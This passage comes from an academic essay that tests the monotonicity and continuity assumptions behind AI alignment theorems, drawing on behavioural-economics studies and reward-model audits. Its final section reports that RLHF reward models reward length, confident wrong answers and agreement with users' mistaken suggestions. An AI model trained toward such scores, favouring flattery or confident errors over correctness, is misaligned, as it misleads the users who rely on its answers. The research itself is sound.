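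Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2018), in *When Risk Is Weird*, proposed that people are put off by the oddness of the transaction rather than by the uncertainty. Shops do not normally sell a coin flip for a gift certificate, and a buyer may suspect a catch. In their experiments, adding an unexplained feature to a riskless purchase lowered the price people would pay by about as much as adding risk did. Adding risk to a transaction that was already strange did not lower the price further.

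On this account, people dislike an attribute of the deal that the original experiment did not list, just as the heart patients seem to have liked an unlisted attribute. Even if the uncertainty itself puts people off, the result is little evidence against the assumption in the alignment theorems, where the utility function ranks states of the world. A person can always prefer $100 to $50 and still dislike buying lotteries, so the effect does not refute either the strict or the weak version of the assumption that utility increases with money. It could, however, mislead analysts who estimate utility from choices between gambles.

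### Ideal points that persist

Some people want less of an attribute even when they fully understand what they are being offered. Redmond and Mokhtarian (2001), in *The Positive Utility of the Commute*, asked about 1,300 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area for their ideal travel time to work. The average answer was about 16 minutes, and few wanted no commute at all, so a model that assumes a shorter commute is always better would misrepresent most of these workers.

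A commute can give people time alone, or a break between work and home. If the answers are accurate, utility falls when the commute becomes shorter than the ideal, so utility is neither strictly nor weakly increasing in "shortness of commute". The assumption still holds for commutes longer than the ideal, where a slightly shorter one is better. The answers may also reflect an unlisted attribute, since a zero-minute commute suggests living next door to the office.

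Taste tests come closer to changing one attribute at a time, because the researcher can add sugar to water without changing anything else. Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019), in *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, found three patterns among people who rated solutions of different strengths. Some liked the solution more as it became sweeter, some liked it less, and some liked it more up to a point and less after that. The third group's ratings violate weak increase, and therefore strict increase. Reversing the sign of the sweetness attribute repairs the assumption for people who dislike sweetness, but makes it fail for people who like it.

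Differences in people's tastes make averages misleading. Suppose one person rates three increasing strengths of an attribute at 2, 6 and 7, and another rates them at 7, 6 and 2. The average ratings are 4.5, 6 and 4.5, which peak in the middle although neither person's ratings do. An average can also rise over the whole range when individual people's ratings peak at different points within it. An analyst should test monotonicity person by person, or at least within groups of people with similar tastes.

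Satiation is much harder to demonstrate than an ideal point. No finite set of ratings can distinguish a flat line from one with a very slight slope, so ratings can show that further gains are too small to detect, but not that they are zero. Afriat's theorem leads to a related conclusion about purchases, as the next section explains. In practice, only a decline can convincingly refute strict increase, and a clear enough decline also refutes weak increase.

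### Income and well-being

Researchers have argued more about satiation for money than for any other attribute. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but not Emotional Well-Being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. People's ratings of their lives as a whole rose with income at every income level, but their day-to-day emotions improved only up to about $75,000 a year.

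Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even above $75,000 per Year*, found no such plateau. More than 33,000 employed Americans used a smartphone app to report how they felt at random moments. Their average well-being rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, well beyond $75,000. In a logarithmic relationship, going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much well-being as going from $500,000 to $1 million, and an extra $1,000 adds about one-twentieth as much at $1 million as at $50,000.

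The two sides then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, reanalysed the smartphone data and found that well-being stopped rising with income only among the least happy 20% of people, at about $100,000. Among happier people it kept rising, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000. They suggested that the earlier survey had missed this because most people already scored near the top, so its questions detected unhappiness better than they distinguished degrees of happiness.

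Killingsworth's later *Money and Happiness* (2024) extends the comparison to the very rich. It reports that people with fortunes in the millions or more were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people who earned $500,000 a year. Evidence that satisfaction declines at very high incomes is weaker. *Happiness, Income Satiation and Turning Points around the World* (Jebb and colleagues, 2018) found that in some regions people with very high incomes rated their lives lower than people with somewhat less. Few people in any survey earn that much, so these estimates rest on much less data than estimates of the rise at lower incomes.

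For most people, the evidence is compatible with utility that strictly increases with income over the range researchers have studied. A plateau among the unhappiest people would contradict strict increase above about $100,000, but not weak increase. A decline at the highest incomes, if real, would contradict both at those incomes.

All of these studies compare different people, however, so they do not show what would happen if one person's income rose while everything else stayed the same, as the definition requires. Richer people may differ in health, work or temperament, and cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful. The studies also measure well-being rather than preference. Someone whose mood would not improve with a larger salary may still want one, perhaps to give the money away.

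### Treating a violation as noise or as preference

A modeller who finds violations can keep a monotone utility function and treat them as random error, or let utility decrease where the data show people preferring less of an attribute. The first approach fits most of the dominance failures in health surveys, because random error alone would produce at least as many. It also fits the dinnerware reversal if the modeller wants utility to represent informed judgement. The heart patients' choices call for a third approach, which is to add a term for having a device. This term accounts for much of what they chose and leaves utility decreasing in risk.

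When people have an ideal level of an attribute, treating violations of monotonicity as error can produce bad advice. Suppose people rate four levels of sweetness at 3, 5, 7 and 5. The best-fitting straight line slopes upwards by 0.8 per level, so a modeller who uses it will recommend the sweetest drink, or one sweeter still, although people like the third level best. The best-fitting weakly increasing curve gives 3, 5, 6 and 6, so it scores the third and fourth levels equally even though people like the fourth noticeably less.

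Collecting more ratings helps the modeller choose between the two approaches. If the drop from 7 to 5 is due to chance, it should shrink as more people rate the drinks, and it should not recur when the same people taste them again. If the drop persists, the modeller needs a utility function that can have a peak, which fitted choice models allow.

The decision matters most for Theorem 3, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about using a proxy safely, because the theorem requires the slope of true utility in the current state. At the fourth level of sweetness, the straight line gives a slope of 0.8, even though utility fell by 2 between the third level and the fourth. A designer who trusted the line would include sweetness in the proxy and have the robot add more sugar.

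## Testing whether utility jumps

Continuity is harder to test than strict monotonicity, which a single choice of a clearly dominated option contradicts unless the choice was a mistake. No single choice can contradict continuity, because continuity concerns what happens to utility as a change in the attributes shrinks towards zero, and the options in any survey or market differ by a definite amount.

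### What continuity makes possible

A utility function summarises a person's preferences. Preferences are complete if they rank every pair of states. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. They are continuous if, whenever A is better than B, every state close enough to A is better than every state close enough to B. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that if preferences over lists of numbers have all three properties, a continuous utility function can represent them.

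Suppose someone has lexicographic preferences, ranking states by community well-being and using advertising revenue only to break ties. These preferences are complete, transitive and strictly monotonic. But they are not continuous, because a state with well-being 5 and revenue 1 is preferred to one with well-being 5 and revenue 0, yet the preference reverses if the second state gains any well-being at all.

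No real-valued function U represents these preferences, whether continuous or not:

1. For every level w of well-being, the state (w, 1) is better than (w, 0), so U(w, 1) is greater than U(w, 0). Some fraction lies between these two values.
2. If v is a higher level than w, then (v, 0) is better than (w, 1). The gap for v therefore lies entirely above the gap for w, and the two gaps contain different fractions.
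3. Every real number w would then have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions.

The argument requires well-being to vary continuously. If the first attribute is a count, such as the number n of people whose rights are respected, and revenue r is never negative, then n + r/(1 + r) represents the lexicographic ranking, because the second term never reaches 1. So someone who would not sell a right at any price can still have a utility function. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs require attributes that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and a count changes only by whole numbers.

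Continuity is also not necessary for a utility function to exist. In the earlier example, the person who gains a bonus of 5 when beauty reaches 2 has a utility function that jumps at that point.

Even in theory, checking one attribute at a time can miss a jump. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, give the textbook example xy/(x² + y²), with the value 0 at the origin. The function is 0 everywhere on both axes, so varying one attribute from the origin shows no change. Along the diagonal, however, it equals 1/2 everywhere except at the origin. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, add a function that is continuous along every straight line but jumps when approached along a curve. Neither function is monotonic. If a function is monotonic, continuity in each attribute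 guarantees continuity overall, so it makes sense to test monotonicity first.

### Continuity over lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility has a different continuity axiom, which is easy to confuse with Debreu's. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. The axiom requires that a lottery between A and C be better than B if the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B if the chance of A is small enough. Here the probabilities vary while the outcomes stay fixed.

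A student who values a pass at 1 and a fail at 0, and maximises expected utility, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom even though the student's utility jumps at the pass mark. Citing von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore does not justify the alignment theorems' assumption that utility is continuous.

The best-known objection to the lottery axiom concerns death. Uyanik and Khan quote a 1966 discussion by the economist Kenneth Arrow that compares three actions. The first brings a cent and the second brings nothing, both without risk. The third brings a cent but carries a tiny probability of death. The axiom implies that the third action is better than the second if the probability is small enough. Arrow admitted that this may sound outrageous but thought it reasonable, because the probability might be one in a million or one in ten billion.

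If someone values small risks in proportion to their probability, accepting a one-in-a-million risk of death for a cent means valuing their life at $10,000. At one in ten billion, the value is $100 million. A person violates the axiom only if they would reject every such offer, however small the risk. Rejecting the one-in-a-million offer therefore doesn't violate it, and no finite list of offers can establish a violation.

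### What a finite number of choices can show

The same problem arises for continuity in the attributes, and a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 makes it precise. Suppose an analyst records a finite number of purchases, and each time the consumer faces fixed prices and chooses a bundle of goods within a budget. By the theorem, if any locally nonsatiated preferences explain the purchases, then so does a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave.

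*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) proves the theorem by constructing this function. The construction works even for a consumer whose true utility has a jump. Suppose true utility is x + y, plus 5 if y is at least 2, and the consumer makes three purchases.

| Price of x | Price of y | Budget | Best bundle (x, y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
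| 1 | 2 | 6 | (2, 2) | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | (0, 7) | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | (5, 0) | 5 |

The bonus determines the first choice, because without it the consumer would spend the whole budget on x and buy (6, 0). In the third case, two units of y would cost 6, so the consumer cannot get the bonus.

To build a continuous function, the analyst gives each purchase t a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the utility of an extra unit of money. For every pair of purchases s and t, these must satisfy

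uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

The levels 6, 7 and 5 work here, with every λ equal to 1. Each purchase then gives a linear function, and the new utility function is the smallest of the three:

U(x, y) = min(x + 2y, 2x + y, x + 3y).

This function is continuous, strictly increasing and concave, and it explains all three purchases. Every bundle within the first budget satisfies x + 2y ≤ 6, so its utility is at most 6, and (2, 2) reaches that maximum. By the same reasoning, utility is at most 7 in the second budget and at most 5 in the third.

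Under this function, (4, 1) is as good as (2, 2) in the first budget, but a continuous function can explain the purchases without such ties. Dziewulski and colleagues report a related theorem. Applied to these purchases, it gives a continuous, strictly increasing and strictly concave function that makes each chosen bundle the only best one in its budget.

Some data would rule out every function of this kind. Suppose the consumer also bought (5, 0) when x cost 1 and y cost 0.5. That bundle then cost 5, and (2, 2) would have cost 3. In the first purchase, (2, 2) cost 6 and (5, 0) would have cost 5. Each bundle was chosen when the other was cheaper, so a locally nonsatiated consumer would have to prefer each to the other, which is impossible. By Afriat's theorem, only cycles like this one, possibly through a longer chain of bundles, can refute the model. Such a cycle rules out utility functions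 with jumps as well as continuous ones.

Purchases at given prices cannot isolate strict monotonicity either. Someone who dislikes beauty will never buy any, and neither will someone who likes it slightly but finds it too expensive. To tell them apart, an analyst must offer more beauty for free, as a dominance test does. Dziewulski and colleagues cite results by Nishimura, Ok and Quah showing that, for a finite number of such choices from closed and bounded sets, strictly monotonic preferences explain the data if and only if a continuous, strictly increasing utility function does. Assuming continuity as well as strict monotonicity therefore rules out no results that a finite survey could produce.

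Observing choices from curved budgets does not help test whether utility jumps. Forges and Minelli extended Afriat's theorem to sets of options defined by an upper limit on any continuous, strictly increasing function, such as the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 from the earlier examples. The utility function in their result is still continuous and strictly increasing, but it need not be concave. An analyst who observed choices from such sets might therefore refute concavity, which Theorem 3 uses, but not continuity.

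When goods are indivisible, choices that look like a cycle may still be consistent. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a consumer buys one unit of x when x costs 3 and y costs 2, then one unit of y when the prices are reversed. This looks like a cycle because the consumer chose the more expensive good both times. But if goods come only in whole units and the consumer has 3 to spend, the utility function x + y explains both purchases, because the money left over after buying the cheaper good could not buy anything else. If the consumer could have spent that money on something divisible, the cycle would be a real contradiction.

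With infinitely many observations, the conclusion changes. Dziewulski and colleagues adapt an example by Philip Reny in which a consumer first chooses (1, 0) when both goods cost 1. The bundle (0, 1) was also affordable, so it cannot be better than (1, 0). When the prices are 1 and 2, the consumer chooses (3/t, 1 − 2/t) for t = 2, 3, 4 and so on, with a budget that just covers each bundle. Each bundle costs more than the one before, so it must be better, and all of them must be better than (1, 0). The bundles approach (0, 1), so if utility had no downward jump there, (0, 1) would also have to be better than (1, 0), which contradicts the first choice.

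The missing property is upper semicontinuity, which the harm result for Actual Balance uses at the robot's final state. The contradiction requires the whole infinite sequence of purchases, because a continuous function can fit any finite number of them.

Continuity may still have another kind of empirical content. Ghosh and colleagues quote Köbberling and Wakker's view that its main empirical meaning is solvability, which holds that if one level of an attribute makes an option better than a reference option and another level makes it worse, some level makes the two equally good. An interviewer can look for this level by asking how much extra well-being would exactly make up for a loss of revenue. No such level exists for someone who uses revenue only to break ties, because they would refuse the trade if well-being stayed the same and accept it if well-being rose at all. But the interviewer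 can only narrow the range in which a person switches from refusing to accepting, and a person may also name a figure just because they were asked for one.

Assuming continuity makes finite data more useful. *Recovering utility* (2023) considers a person with continuous, weakly monotonic preferences who chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. It proves that an experimenter can plan a growing series of finite experiments so that any continuous, weakly monotonic preferences that fully fit the answers get closer and closer to the person's own. The analyst learns about untested options by assuming that they resemble nearby tested ones, but cannot check that assumption with the data.

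### A technical or a behavioural assumption

Since finite data cannot refute continuity, many theorists treat it as a mathematical convenience. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, quote Peter Wakker as saying that assumptions like this are "merely 'technical'" and have no empirical implications by themselves. They say they shortened the passage, so it may not convey his full view.

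Khan and Uyanık argue that such assumptions can have behavioural consequences when combined with others. Their leading example is David Schmeidler's 1971 theorem about preferences over a connected set of options, which is one that does not split into separate pieces. If the preferences are continuous and transitive, and at least one option is strictly better than another, then the preferences are complete, meaning the person can compare any two options.

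In a world of attributes, a short argument shows why. Suppose someone with strictly monotonic preferences cannot rank states A and B. Start from a state with less of everything than either, which is worse than both, and move gradually to A. At some point, the state stops being worse than both. By continuity, it is still at most as good as each of them at that point, so it must be exactly as good as one of them. If it is exactly as good as A, then A is at most as good as B. If it is exactly as good as B, then B is at most as good as A. Either way, the person can rank A and B, which contradicts the assumption.

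Uyanik and Khan prove a version that needs continuity only along straight lines and transitivity only for indifference, provided that the sets of equally good options are convex. They too conclude that continuity is more than a technicality. Whether preferences count as continuous can depend on the exact definition. Suppose a person ranks two states only when one dominates the other, so that their preferences are transitive but incomplete. Uyanik and Khan note that these preferences satisfy half of the usual definition of continuity, because the states at least as good as any given state form a closed set, as do those at most as good. They fail the other half, which requires the strictly better and strictly worse states to form open sets.

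Wakker's point and Schmeidler's are compatible. No finite set of choices refutes continuity alone, but evidence that people cannot rank some states counts against continuity, transitivity and strict monotonicity taken together. This makes Reviewer 4's doubt about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model more serious, because someone who shares it cannot drop completeness and keep the other assumptions.

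An interviewer could look for incomparable states by slightly improving one of two options. If a person says that neither a career in law nor one in music is better, the two might be equally good. A slightly higher salary in law should then make the person prefer law. If it does not, the person was probably unable to compare the careers. A survey that forces a choice between the two would not detect this.

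### Prices that drop at round numbers

Some prices appear to jump. In *Heuristic Thinking and Limited Attention in the Car Market*, Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor (2012) analysed more than 22 million wholesale used-car transactions and found that prices dropped suddenly as mileage passed each multiple of 10,000. According to *Limited Attention in the Car Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the drops were about $150 to $200 at each threshold from 10,000 to 100,000 miles. Prices also dropped by smaller amounts at multiples of 1,000.

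Lacetera and colleagues attribute the price drops to left-digit bias, the tendency to focus on the first digit of a number and partly ignore the rest. A car does not suddenly wear out when its odometer passes 80,000. A real change at a particular mileage, such as the end of a warranty, could explain some drops, but not a pattern that follows the digits so closely. The wholesale buyers were dealers, but the evidence in the working paper (Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor, 2011) fitted best with inattention among the dealers' customers. Busse, Lacetera and colleagues (2013) found that retail prices and the number of cars sold also dropped at the 10,000-mile marks.

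Inattention can turn smooth utility into a jump. Suppose each mile lowers a car's true value by 6 cents, but buyers register only 70% of the miles after the first digit. A car with 79,999 miles then seems to have about 77,000. One mile later, it seems to have 80,000, so its price falls by about $180. Between thresholds, the price falls by only about 4 cents a mile. The total fall over each full 10,000 miles is still $600, the same as if buyers were fully attentive.

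An analyst who treated these prices as a direct measure of utility would overstate the importance of the mile from 79,999 to 80,000 by a factor of 3,000. In a theorem about what people care about, utility should be continuous in mileage, and the jump belongs in the model of how buyers read odometers. The analyst should still keep the jump when predicting sale prices, because prices do drop at that point.

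### Free chocolate and certain gains

Shampanier, Mazar and Ariely (2007), in *Zero as a Special Price*, offered people a choice between a Lindt truffle for about 15 cents and a Hershey's Kiss for one cent. Of those who bought something, roughly three-quarters chose the truffle. When both prices fell by one cent, which made the Kiss free but left the price difference unchanged, only about three in ten chose the truffle.

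A jump in the utility of money is a poor explanation because it would have to occur exactly at the amount each customer already had, whether $10 or $10,000. A function of the final amounts of chocolate and money cannot plausibly do this. More likely, people enjoy getting something free, or find a choice without a cost easier to make. The effect was weaker when people had to compare the chocolates carefully before choosing, which suggests that attention explains at least part of it. If the pleasure of getting something free lasts, however, it is an attribute missing from the list. Because "free or not" has only two levels, continuity does not limit how much utility can change between them.

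The certainty effect is a similar change close to a probability of 1. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% chose the certain amount. But when both probabilities were divided by four, giving a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the larger prize.

These majority choices do not fit expected utility, whether or not the utility of money jumps. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that 3,000 pounds has more than 80% of the utility of 4,000 pounds, and the second implies that it has less. So the conflict comes from how people treat probabilities. They seem to give certainty extra weight, but a weight that rises steeply just below certainty would explain the choices as well as one that jumps at certainty.

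These three findings show that recorded choices can change sharply over a very small difference, but none of them is good evidence of a jump in how people value states of the world. An AI system trained to predict such choices may learn these sharp changes and treat them as part of what people want.

### A limit on how fast utility can change

Suppose again that someone gains a bonus of 5 when beauty, y, reaches 2. In a second version, the bonus rises steadily from 0 to 5 between y = 1.99 and y = 2. Only the second utility function is continuous. But the two differ only when y is strictly between 1.99 and 2, so an analyst who measures beauty in steps of 0.01 gets identical data from both.

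A robot that moves in steps of 0.01 can't tell them apart either. If it lowers y from 2 to 1.99, the person loses the whole bonus in both cases. Continuity promises that a small enough step would do little harm, but not how small the step has to be. The practical question is how much utility can change in one step, which suggests replacing continuity with bounded steepness:

If no attribute differs by more than h between two feasible states, their true utilities differ by at most D.

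h is the largest change the optimiser makes to any attribute in one step. For the utility function x + y and h = 0.01, D is 0.02. Adding the bonus raises D to 5.02, whether the bonus is a jump or a ramp. If utility has a known maximum slope L in each of n attributes, D can be set to nLh, but the condition also allows jumps smaller than D.

With this condition, an analyst can check Actual Balance without assuming any form of continuity. Suppose the robot gets within h of its final state in every attribute. The human's utility is then at most D above its value in the final state. The human is therefore certain to be worse off than at the start if

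U(s⁰) − mₖ > D,

where mₖ is the best utility attainable with the unmentioned attribute k at its lower bound. In the two-attribute world, starting from (3, 3), the left-hand side is 6 − 4.25 = 1.75, so harm is certain for any D below 1.75.

The condition also gives the right result in the earlier case, where a robot kept a bonus of 5 by keeping beauty just above zero. The starting utility was 9 and mₖ was 4.25, so the margin is 4.75. The jump makes D at least 5, which is more than the margin, so the condition does not guarantee harm.

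To estimate D, an analyst can measure utility at both ends of an attribute's range and repeatedly halve the range. This works well if utility is weakly increasing, because no change within an interval can then exceed the total rise across it, and the analyst can skip intervals with a small enough rise. Suppose y runs from 0 to 4, with x held fixed, and the analyst skips intervals with a rise of at most 1. With the bonus at y = 2, ten measurements between the endpoints are enough to find an interval less than 0.01 wide in which utility rises by about 5. Checking every step of 0.01 would take about 400 measurements.

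If instead every interval passes while it is still at least as wide as h, a change of up to h in that attribute can alter utility by at most 2, because such a change overlaps at most two intervals. The analyst must repeat the test for the other attributes, and at several levels of each. If utility is not monotonic, the test could miss a narrow spike inside an interval whose ends have the same utility. Measurement error also limits the method, since few people can reliably say how much they would value a change of 0.01.

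### Why stopping after a fall can be too late

Neth's suggestion to stop the robot as soon as things get worse also depends on how steeply utility changes. Suppose the world starts at (2, 4), on the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ = 20, and the robot maximises x. True utility is x + y, plus a bonus of 5 as long as y is at least 3.5. As the robot lowers y from 4 to 3.5, utility rises from 11 to about 11.62, so the rule doesn't stop it. When y falls to 3.49, utility drops to about 6.62, and the rule stops the robot only after the bonus is lost.

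Smaller steps help if the bonus fades over a range, but not if it disappears at once. The table shows the loss in the step that triggers the rule, for a jump at 3.5 and for a bonus that fades steadily from 3.5 to 3.49.

| Reduction in y per step | Loss with a jump | Loss with a fading bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.001 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 5.00 | 0.05 |

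A designer who wants to lose at most 0.05 before stopping must therefore know that the bonus fades over a range of 0.01 and choose the step size to match. The designer cannot learn this from past steps, because utility rose smoothly up to 3.5.

If steepness is bounded, so that utility falls by at most D per step, the designer can limit the damage in advance. If the designer measures utility after every step and stops at the first fall, the loss from the last measured value is at most D. If the measurement arrives k steps late, the loss can reach (k + 1)D. With D = 0.02 and a delay of 100 steps, that is about 2, a third of the utility at (3, 3) in the version without a bonus. Moving the robot back may not recover the loss if a species has died out or a community has lost trust.

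## Checking a machine-learned reward model

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements instead of writing down a utility function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, and then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is a proxy utility in the sense of the theorems, because training pushes the language model to maximise it. Some developers also read it as an estimate of what people want.

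A reward model is easier to test than a person, since anyone with a copy can score any text as often as they like. Testing it also matters more for the theorems, because Theorem 1 places conditions on the proxy but not on true utility.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person, or another AI system, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, from the 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links those picks to scores:

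P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. The formula is the logit one from the dominance tests, with scores in place of utilities. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average logarithm of this probability over the picks people made (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025, *reWordBench*).

The formula fixes how a gap in score translates into choices, but it does not restrict how the score depends on the answer, so r may rise, fall or jump. It does rule out giving one consideration absolute priority. Suppose people always choose the answer that protects someone's privacy, whatever the other answer offers. No finite gap makes the probability of that choice exactly 100%, so training can only keep widening the gap. At a probability of 99.9% the gap is 6.9 points, which a language model could still make up through other qualities of its answer.

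Comparisons also leave part of r undetermined. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) note that adding to r an amount that depends only on the prompt changes none of the probabilities. Scores for answers to different prompts are therefore not comparable, and a test of monotonicity has to keep the prompt fixed. The size of the scores matters even when the ranking stays the same, because RLHF usually penalises a language model for moving far from its original behaviour, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving that penalty.

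The formula treats mistakes as random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that people's mistakes are often systematic; for example, the wording of a question can sway their answers. A reward model that treats such mistakes as noise will learn them as preferences. If annotators skim and pick whichever answer looks more thorough, the model will score longer answers higher, even if no annotator wants longer answers.

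### What the form of the model guarantees

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features, r = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It is continuous, and it is strictly increasing in exactly the features with positive weights, so anyone can check monotonicity by reading the weights.

Some larger models end with a step like this. Wu and colleagues trained a network on HelpSteer2, a data set that gives each answer five ratings, and combined the five predicted ratings linearly into one score. In an invented example, such a model gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and verbosity a weight of −0.4. The score strictly increases in predicted correctness, but the network predicts correctness from the text, and that prediction is not guaranteed to rise when the answer becomes more correct.

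A standard neural network alternates weighted sums with simple continuous functions, so its output is a continuous function of its numerical inputs. Hard routing can make the output discontinuous. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Suppose inputs below 1 go to an expert that outputs 2x, and all others go to an expert that outputs 5 − x. Both experts are continuous, but the network's output jumps from 2 to 4 at x = 1.

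Continuity in a reward model's numerical inputs means little, because the actual input is text, and no text lies halfway between "safe" and "unsafe". If we treat every text as separate from every other, any scoring function counts as continuous, just as any function on a grid of whole numbers does. Continuity restricts the scoring function only once we choose a distance between texts. Counting changed characters is a poor choice, since adding "not" changes few characters but reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. Distance in meaning is closer to what the theorems need, but it is harder to measure.

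### Raising one attribute at a time

To test monotonicity, an analyst edits each answer in a set to raise a single attribute and counts how often the score rises. For example, if an analyst adds one correct and relevant fact to each of 400 answers and the score rises in 340 cases, the rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81.5% to 88.5%.

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the other 60 cases are not random errors like those survey respondents make. If even one of the 60 edits added a fact and changed no other listed attribute, the score is not strictly increasing in the number of facts. Hardly any network would pass this test over all possible texts, so the rate is the useful result. The interval reflects uncertainty from sampling these 400 answers from many similar ones, not randomness in the model. An analyst should also report how many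 of the 60 were exact ties, which a weakly increasing score allows, and how far the score fell in the rest.

Clean edits are hard to make because analysts usually ask a language model to rewrite the answers, and it tends to change more than the attribute being tested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked.

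| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, correctly shows no effect. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite every answer twice and compare only the rewritten versions. They prove that the errors cancel on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. The second condition is a limited form of additive separability. The method costs about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

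The method found much smaller effects of length in leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards length may come from how researchers measured it. However, the method estimates an average effect, which can be positive even if the score falls in a third of cases. It can show whether a score tends to rise with an attribute, but checking for a strict increase requires counting the individual cases where the score falls, and the errors introduced by rewriting may not cancel in those cases.

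### Length, confidence and agreement

Later tests still find that length affects scores, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer averaging 171 words, and a wordy version of the correct answer averaging 477. The two correct versions should beat the wrong answer equally often, but for all five models they did not. An older model, built on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance with the concise correct answers but usually scored the wordy ones above the wrong answers. Several newer models penalised wordiness, sometimes enough to score a correct answer below a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

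*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measures the effect on one test set of paired moral scenarios. Each additional token (a word or part of a word) raised the log-odds of a scenario winning by 0.07 to 0.14, depending on the reward model. If two scenarios were otherwise evenly matched, ten extra tokens would raise the longer one's chance of winning from 50% to between 67% and 80%. The paired scenarios were almost equally long on average, so adjusting for length changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that features such as exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs can also raise scores.

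People don't want more of any of these features for its own sake. Readers want an answer to be as long as the question requires, so the ideal length varies with the question. A score that always rises or always falls with length is therefore wrong.

Confidence is good in a correct answer and bad in a wrong one, so the ideal order from best to worst is correct and direct, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, and wrong and direct. Fein and colleagues added the phrase "I'm not entirely sure" to answers and found that all five reward models favoured directness even when the answer was wrong. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A simple test would find that the models' scores increase with confidence, but people's preferences do not, so the models are more monotonic in confidence than the people they are supposed to represent.

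A reward model can give more weight to agreement with the user than to correctness. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The model then scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Few users would choose to trade correctness for agreement if they knew which answer was right. The result does not prove that the score decreases as correctness increases, because the wrong answer also agreed more with the user.

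Fein and colleagues reduced the simpler biases after training. They found the direction in a network's internal activity that separates wordy answers from concise ones, and removed the part of the activity that lies along it. In the DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method failed for agreement, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

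### Edits that keep the meaning

The practical counterpart of a continuity test is to reword an answer without changing its meaning and measure how much the score changes. If the distance between texts is their difference in meaning, the two versions are at distance zero and should get the same score. Any large change breaks the limit on how steeply the score can change, which could replace continuity, and shows that the score depends on something missing from the list of attributes.

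Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The edits included paraphrasing the text, adding typos or quotation marks, and renaming variables in code. In the benchmark's maths questions, every correct answer had its result in a box and every wrong answer had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. With some other edits, leading models did worse than chance. Among seven models of the same type, the one with the highest accuracy on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 kinds of edit.

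They also trained a reward model with an added penalty,

α × (score of the answer − score of its paraphrase)²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares it with a model trained in the standard way.

| Type of question | Standard, original text | Standard, edited | With penalty, original text | With penalty, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
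| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

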